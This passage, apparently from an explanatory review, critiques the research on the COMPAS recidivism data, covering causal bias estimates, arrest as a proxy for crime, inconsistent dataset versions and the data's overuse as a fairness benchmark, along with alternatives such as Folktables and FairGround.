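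They also argued that if ProPublica controlled for age in its regression, it presumably considered age a legitimate reason for a higher score, yet it did not adjust its error rates for age. The two analyses are in tension, but ProPublica could reply that the regression examines why scores differ, while the error rates show whom the mistakes affect.

### A causal estimate from 2026

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tried to address these objections with causal methods. They compared Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics. To do this, they weighted the groups to resemble each other, matched individuals, and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data into groups of similar people. They reported that being Black raised the risk score by 12% to 19%, depending on the method,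 with criminal history, socioeconomic status and location held constant.

Their list of variables does not support that description. It includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language, and legal and custody status, but not prior arrests, current charge, income or employment. It also includes a supervision level, which was probably recommended based on the scores. If so, holding it constant would hide part of any gap.

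The sample also differs from ProPublica's. It has 60,789 rows because it pools three scores for each assessment (failure to appear, general recidivism and violence), and nearly a third of the rows come from probation. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai read the estimated coefficients, 0.12 to 0.19, as percentages. If the coefficients are points on the 1-to-10 scale, they amount to only 3% to 5% of the average score of 3.6.

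Missing questionnaire answers are a more serious problem, and they also affect ProPublica's regression. COMPAS gives two people with identical inputs the same score whatever their race, so a regression that controlled for every input would find no race effect. When researchers control for only some inputs, the race effect they find is the combined effect of the inputs they left out, which here include the whole criminal record. Such a gap may still be unjust, but that depends on which inputs produce it, and the estimate can't show that.

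Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that tools like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data, but they measured this amplification in their own model, which they trained on COMPAS scores. They also treat ProPublica's release as the data used to train COMPAS, although Northpointe had built COMPAS years earlier from other records.

Their most ambitious claim is that fairness constraints do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. They tested two constraints on 1,244 people from a version of the data with Barenstein's correction. One required the model to rate equal shares of Black people and others high risk, and the other required equal error rates. Their published counts give these totals:

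| Model | People rated high risk | Re-arrested people rated high risk | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no constraint | 300 | 210 of 441 | 74% |
| Equal shares rated high risk | 23 | 20 of 441 | 66% |
| Second test, no constraint | 431 | 290 of 441 | 77% |
| Equal error rates | 219 | 180 of 441 | 76% |

The first constraint produced equality by rating almost nobody high risk, so the model made almost no useful distinctions between people. Rating everyone low risk would have been correct for 65%. The second result is more encouraging because the gap in false positive rates between Black people and others shrank from 17 points to 5 with almost no loss of overall accuracy, although the error rates were still not fully equal. The model made about 100 fewer false alarms and missed 110 more people who were re-arrested. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a county weighs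 the two kinds of error.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not deny the losses, but they argue that the losses concern re-arrest, whereas a judge cares about crime. If police arrest Black people too readily, they argue, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime no worse. This is possible, but they had no data on offending to test it, and they acknowledge that a constraint could overcorrect. Bias in arrests also can't easily justify a model that misses nearly all re-arrests, both of Black people and of everyone else.

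### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Arrests misrepresent crime more for some offences than for others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey-based estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests in the United States but 12.5% of illegal drug users. ProPublica's general outcome includes arrests for drugs and other minor offences. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors that found racial differences in the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes as well, although researchers sometimes prefer violent arrests as a cleaner measure.

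No dataset records who actually reoffended, so nobody can simply correct the labels. According to Bao and colleagues, Fogliato and co-authors instead propose a sensitivity analysis in a second paper, assuming various amounts of error and checking how the conclusions change. As a simple example using Barenstein's corrected counts, suppose that 10% of the white defendants with no re-arrest had in fact reoffended without being caught, that their scores resembled those of re-arrested white defendants, and that the labels for Black defendants were right. The positive predictive value for white defendants would rise from 49% to about 60%, above the 55% for Black defendants. The false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23% to 20%, widening the gap that ProPublica criticized.

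The 10% figure is hypothetical, and undetected crime by Black defendants would have the opposite effect. But Northpointe's defence depends heavily on arrests being about equally good evidence of crime for both races, and a fairly modest difference in detection would reverse the remaining gap in predictive value.

Unequal policing affects the inputs as well as the outcome. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who learned as a public defender in New Orleans that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man but meant little for a Black man, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. If the same was true in Broward, controlling for prior arrests in a regression would compare Black defendants with white defendants who had committed more crime, which could make a biased score look fair. The control for prior arrests may therefore have shrunk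 ProPublica's 45% figure too much, although critics usually point to missing controls that would shrink it.

Race is also less certain than it appears in the tables, because sheriff's staff recorded it rather than the defendants themselves. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers' descriptions of a person's race were inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. The Broward categories also treat Hispanic as a race, although US statistics normally treat it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. A Hispanic defendant could therefore be recorded as white or Hispanic depending on who filled in the form, which makes the white group less clearly defined than the Black group.

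### Who was observed, and for how long

People in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again, so ProPublica counted people as not re-arrested only if they had spent two years outside jail and prison. Barenstein found that roughly one in ten people with no new arrest and a screening date before mid-January 2014 did not meet this requirement, mostly because they had been in prison for the original offence. Re-arrested people did not have to meet it, so even the corrected base rate may be slightly too high.

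Judges and prosecutors influence who spends time in custody. If they treat Black and white defendants differently, the defendants left to observe will have been selected differently in each group, and a comparison of error rates will partly reflect that selection.

Detention can also restrict the range of scores. When judges hold the riskiest defendants, fewer people with high scores remain in the follow-up data, and those people may be less risky than their scores suggest. Both effects make a score look worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants than it would if everyone were released. This may explain some of COMPAS's mediocre accuracy in Broward, though Broward's judges are not known to have followed the scores closely.

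ProPublica's two-year window for counting re-arrests continues after a defendant's case has closed. Bao and colleagues object that the outcome therefore includes arrests made when the person was no longer awaiting trial. For example, a defendant released in January, acquitted in June and arrested for an unrelated misdemeanour the following year counts as re-arrested, even though the judge's decision to release him before trial had worked as intended.

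## The data as a benchmark for fairness methods

Many researchers use the Broward data because they need records of real people to test a new method for making predictions fairer, not because they are particularly interested in Broward County. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted the datasets used in 558 fairness articles from major conferences and workshops held between 2014 and mid-2021. COMPAS appeared in 81 articles, about one in seven. Only Adult, a set of US census records from 1994, appeared in more (118). German Credit, a set of loans made by a German bank in the 1970s, came third with 35. The articles used 226 datasets in all, more than 100 of them only once.

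COMPAS compares rather well with Adult and German Credit. Courts do try to predict reoffending, whereas the usual task with Adult, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, has little practical use. German Credit uses the same code for single men as for women who are or were married, so nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex, although researchers went on using sex as a protected attribute for years. Fabris and colleagues credit all three datasets with recording real human processes, including attributes such as race or sex, and having base rates that differ between groups. A familiar dataset also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the method.

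### A typical experiment

In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) used the data in the usual way. They left out the COMPAS score and trained new models to predict re-arrest from seven columns: age, sex, prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, and the degree of the charge. They split the 5,278 Black and white defendants who pass ProPublica's filters into 3,166 for training and 2,112 for testing.

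For each model they reported accuracy and the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups in the share of people the model predicts will be re-arrested. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had based its case on this measure. It doesn't depend on who was re-arrested, so even a perfect predictor would have a gap of 12 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' re-arrest rates.

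To shrink the gap, Kher and colleagues added a penalty to the training of some logistic regressions. The penalty is a chosen weight multiplied by the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. These are some of their results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.05 | 26.20 |
| Decision tree with three levels | 67.00 | 23.92 |
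| Gradient boosted trees | 66.48 | 22.20 |
| Random forest | 66.34 | 22.92 |
| Logistic regression, penalty weight 3 | 66.00 | 19.15 |
| Logistic regression, penalty weight 10 | 63.49 | 15.04 |
| Logistic regression, penalty weight 30 | 61.51 | 13.07 |
| Logistic regression, penalty weight 100 | 57.53 | 6.39 |

Papers often plot such results as a curve, with accuracy on one axis and the gap on the other. The trade-off here is substantial. Reducing the gap from 26 points to 6 lowers accuracy by nearly 10 points, which leaves the model less than 5 points more accurate than predicting no re-arrest for everyone.

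The experiment is much worse at telling good methods apart. Logistic regression beat the three-level tree by 0.05 percentage points, or one person out of 2,112. The best and worst of the four models without a penalty differ by only 15 people. If two equally good models disagreed on 10% of the test cases, chance alone could easily put one of them 20 people ahead. Each model's gap is also uncertain by about 4 points either way.

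Kher and colleagues were testing a procedure that learns which of 18 models to use as cases arrive. They put COMPAS in an appendix and seven other datasets in the main text. They were not trying to rank the models, but the test still needs a best model for the procedure to find. They scored each model as its accuracy minus a weight times its gap, and a weight of just over 0.02 is enough to put the tree ahead of logistic regression.

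They ran the procedure on 10,000 simulated streams of 50,000 cases each. This gives a precise average for the procedure, but every case comes from the same 2,112 people, each of whom appears about 24 times per stream. Repeating the cases can't show which model would do better on new defendants.

### One name, several datasets

A reader might hope to settle such close calls by comparing results across papers. However, "COMPAS" can refer to any of several samples. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used 6,172 people in six racial groups, while Kher and colleagues used two groups. These are some of the versions:

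| People | Who is included | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 7,214 | Everyone in the two-year file | ProPublica's overall error rates |
| 6,216 | The two-year file with Barenstein's correction | Barenstein |
| 6,172 | The two-year file after ProPublica's further filters | Narla |
| 6,150 | Black and white defendants in the two-year file | ProPublica's error rates by race |
| 5,278 | Black and white defendants after the further filters | Flores and colleagues; Kher and colleagues |

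The choice affects how to interpret an accuracy figure. Compared with predicting no re-arrest for everyone, an accuracy of 67% is 14 points better in Kher and colleagues' test set but would be only 3 points better in Barenstein's corrected file. Two papers from 2026 use samples of 6,172 and 5,278 people, which match ProPublica's original counts exactly, so they still include people who Barenstein showed in 2019 should be left out.

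Researchers also use the columns differently. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) merged Asian and Native American defendants into an "Other" group and used the two-year re-arrest column as the outcome. Some papers use a different outcome column, which Fabris and colleagues describe as covering two years and others describe as eventual reoffending. According to Fabris and colleagues, there is no standard way to prepare the data beyond ProPublica's own filters, which do not fix the known problems.

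Keeping all six racial groups means that some comparisons rest on very few people. Narla measures the gap between the most and least favoured groups, but the data contain only 11 Native American defendants. A test set with 30% of the people would have about three of them, so changing one prediction would move that group's rate by 33 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard fairness metrics often flag violations in small groups when the differences are essentially noise.

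In Narla's results, which cover COMPAS and several other datasets, a standard fairness adjustment failed to reduce large disparities in 5 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Each failure reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or fitted the decision thresholds on held-out data.

Researchers have known about this fragility for years. According to Narla, Friedler and colleagues found in 2019 that the results of fairness methods were sensitive to how the data were split into training and test sets. In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues traced much of the variation in earlier comparisons to models whose settings had not been tuned, and found that how the data were cleaned could also affect how well a fairness method worked. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that build fairness into training, proposed standard ways to prepare and split the data because inconsistent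 practices had led to different results. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reported that papers still often did not document these choices.

Predictions for individuals can be even less stable than the averages. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper and colleagues trained models on different samples of the data and found that predictions for some people varied so much that the decision was effectively arbitrary. They built a method that combines many models and declines to predict in such cases. It did reasonably well on accuracy and fairness, but they doubted that these metrics should carry much weight in practice when arbitrariness was so common.

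Software can also add randomness. Narla got different results from identical runs because the fairness tool made some decisions at random, so Narla had to fix the tool's random seed separately.

Other datasets have these problems too, but they matter more when the test set has only about 2,000 people, as it does with COMPAS. A one-point improvement on a single split is very weak evidence that a method works better.

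### What happens after the prediction

Bao and colleagues' main objection, which larger samples and standard splits would not answer, is that a fairer score on these data is little evidence that anyone would be treated more fairly, because judges and local officials decide how to use the score. Judge Hurley in Broward, for example, said he no longer relied on the scores. Some studies suggest that judges depart from a tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though the effect on detention is unclear.

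Officials also decide what a label leads to. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of re-arrest for people labelled "high risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. The guidelines for one widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, say that nobody should use it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, which adopted it in 2015, recommended detention for people with the highest score.

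Fabris and colleagues point out that the Broward files do not clearly indicate whether a defendant was detained or released before trial, so researchers who want to estimate the effect of a different release policy have to make their own assumptions.

### Choices that researchers inherit

Researchers who copy an earlier experiment also copy its judgements about what matters. For example, choosing re-arrest as the outcome to minimise favours keeping people in jail, where they have little chance to commit crimes outside. The accuracy figure does not include the harm that jail does to them and their families. A researcher may think fewer re-arrests justify that harm, but someone who downloads the file and predicts its last column may never have considered the question.

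Bao and colleagues also report that one of them had reviewed several papers for leading machine-learning conferences that mistakenly treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want. This is easy to do with the equal opportunity criterion, which is meant for benefits such as loans. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. In the COMPAS data, the value 1 means a re-arrest. A researcher who takes 1 to be the good outcome will therefore equalize, across groups, the chance that people who go on to be re-arrested are labelled high risk.

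When re-arrest is coded as the favourable outcome, equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates but does not constrain false positive rates. A model could pass the test and still have the gap in false positive rates that made the data famous. To protect people who are not re-arrested, the researcher would have to code "no re-arrest" as the favourable outcome.

Bao and colleagues argue that such experiments keep appearing because of how computer science conferences work. Authors may have less than a week to answer reviewers who ask for another experiment, which favours any free dataset with people and demographic labels in it. Reviewers may also reject a paper that lacks the expected comparison on a familiar benchmark. Each new paper that uses COMPAS then gives the next author another reason to include it. Reviewers at these conferences check claims about the method far more closely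 than claims about criminal justice.

This account fits the survey's counts, which Fabris and colleagues explain similarly. Neither group measured how often reviewers demand COMPAS, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What Bao and colleagues recommend

Bao and colleagues want researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic example for new fairness methods and to stop drawing broad conclusions about criminal justice from such experiments. They do not object to all research with criminal-justice data, but they recommend working with people who study the courts and know how agencies collect the records and use the scores. Such collaboration is slow, since getting access to data can take months, and it is hard to fit around conference deadlines.

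For papers that only need to show how a method behaves, they suggest well-designed simulations. Simulations have a large advantage over the Broward data because the researcher knows who actually offended, which nobody can determine from ProPublica's files. She can create a population in which two groups offend equally often but police arrest one group more often, train a model on the arrests, and check whether a fairness method helps when judged by the offences.

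A researcher who simulates data can also make the dataset as large as she likes. Zehlike and colleagues, for example, simulated 100,000 people with known true and predicted scores before turning to COMPAS. But a researcher can, even unintentionally, design a simulation that favors her method. Real data provide some protection against this, so simulations are most convincing when someone else designed them or when the paper tries a wide range of assumptions.

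Bao and colleagues also ask conferences to set rules for how authors use and document criminal-justice data. They leave open whether a good benchmark for something like the court system can exist.

### Reasons to keep using the data

Zehlike and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues' criticism but still use COMPAS. Their method adjusts the scores of an existing tool to reach a chosen compromise between calibration and the two balance conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible. They used COMPAS because Kleinberg and colleagues had discussed it as an example of the conflict, and they wanted to compare findings on the same case.

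This is a reasonable defence, partly because their experiment needs the COMPAS scores. Public records that combine the scores of a tool in use with people's later arrests are rare, and they remain valuable for auditing that tool or studying how to correct it. But the typical benchmark experiment discards the scores and keeps a fairly small table of ages, charges and prior offences, so the rarity of the scores doesn't justify using the data.

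Comparison with earlier work is a better reason to choose these data, if the new paper uses the same people, columns and split as the old one. Otherwise the results may differ because the data were prepared differently.

Well-intentioned researchers also need to understand the context of the data. Zehlike and colleagues treat a COMPAS score of 5 as a 50% chance of reoffending, and criticise the tool for falling short of 90% accuracy at scores of 1 and 10. Northpointe's scores are ranks, not probabilities, so this comparison can't show that the tool works badly.

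### A version with equal base rates

Some researchers now alter the data to suit their question. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether people decide more fairly when a chart warns them that an AI system may be biased. They showed criminal records to 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, and asked them whether to grant parole. They removed the link between race and reoffending from the records because participants might have learned it during the study.

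They first sampled equal numbers of people for each combination of race, sex and outcome. They then copied each criminal history to the other combinations of race and sex, keeping the outcome the same. For example, a white woman with a battery charge and no later offence gained three counterparts: a white man, a Black woman and a Black man. This procedure makes base rates in the new data equal across the groups.

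Participants showed less racial and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but the charts were only marginally better than AI recommendations without charts. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated, and the recommendations were balanced to favour no group.

The altered data suit this experiment but would make a poor general benchmark. Equal base rates remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that many fairness methods try to resolve. The copied people's outcomes are also assumptions, since nobody observed them. Narla cites a study of hiring data by Sariola and colleagues in which equalising base rates appeared to produce parity, but data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

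The parole setting also fits the data poorly. Daish and colleagues chose it to make the task more realistic, but ProPublica's file covers people scored before trial, many of whom were never sent to prison. Daish and colleagues also reused defendants' names, shuffled among people of the same race and sex, and plan to publish the result, so a real person's name could appear beside a stranger's criminal record. The original files already contain names, which, as Fabris and colleagues note, makes the defendants trivial to identify.

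### Folktables and FairGround

Ding and colleagues released Folktables in 2021 to replace Adult with newer and much larger census data. Kher and colleagues used its income task for California, which has 195,665 people, and tested their models on 78,266 of them. With a test set of that size, the sampling error in accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points either way, compared with 2 points in their COMPAS test. Logistic regression scored 81.8% and the three-level tree 74.7%, a difference of about 5,600 correct predictions, compared with one on COMPAS.

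Folktables is therefore far better for comparing methods. It also has enough people to compare five racial and ethnic groups, although the smallest makes up less than 4% of the test set. But its income task keeps the arbitrary $50,000 cutoff that Fabris and colleagues criticised in the Adult dataset. Folktables contains no arrests and no scores from a tool in use, so it can't replace the Broward data for anyone studying risk assessment.

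FairGround, which Simson and Fabris (2025) present in *Bias Begins with Data*, addresses the field's dependence on a few datasets. It contains 44 tabular datasets, descriptions of their features relevant to fairness, and software to load and prepare them consistently. This makes it easier to check whether a method works in more than one setting and harder for two papers to accidentally use different samples under the same name, but it does not make the datasets' labels more accurate.

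Researchers also need to check which data they have loaded. Narla reported eight evaluations, including one on law school admissions and another labelled as a benchmark corpus. The original source for the law school data was unavailable, so Narla loaded a copy from FairGround, which turned out to be the same dataset as the corpus. The eight evaluations therefore use seven independent sources.
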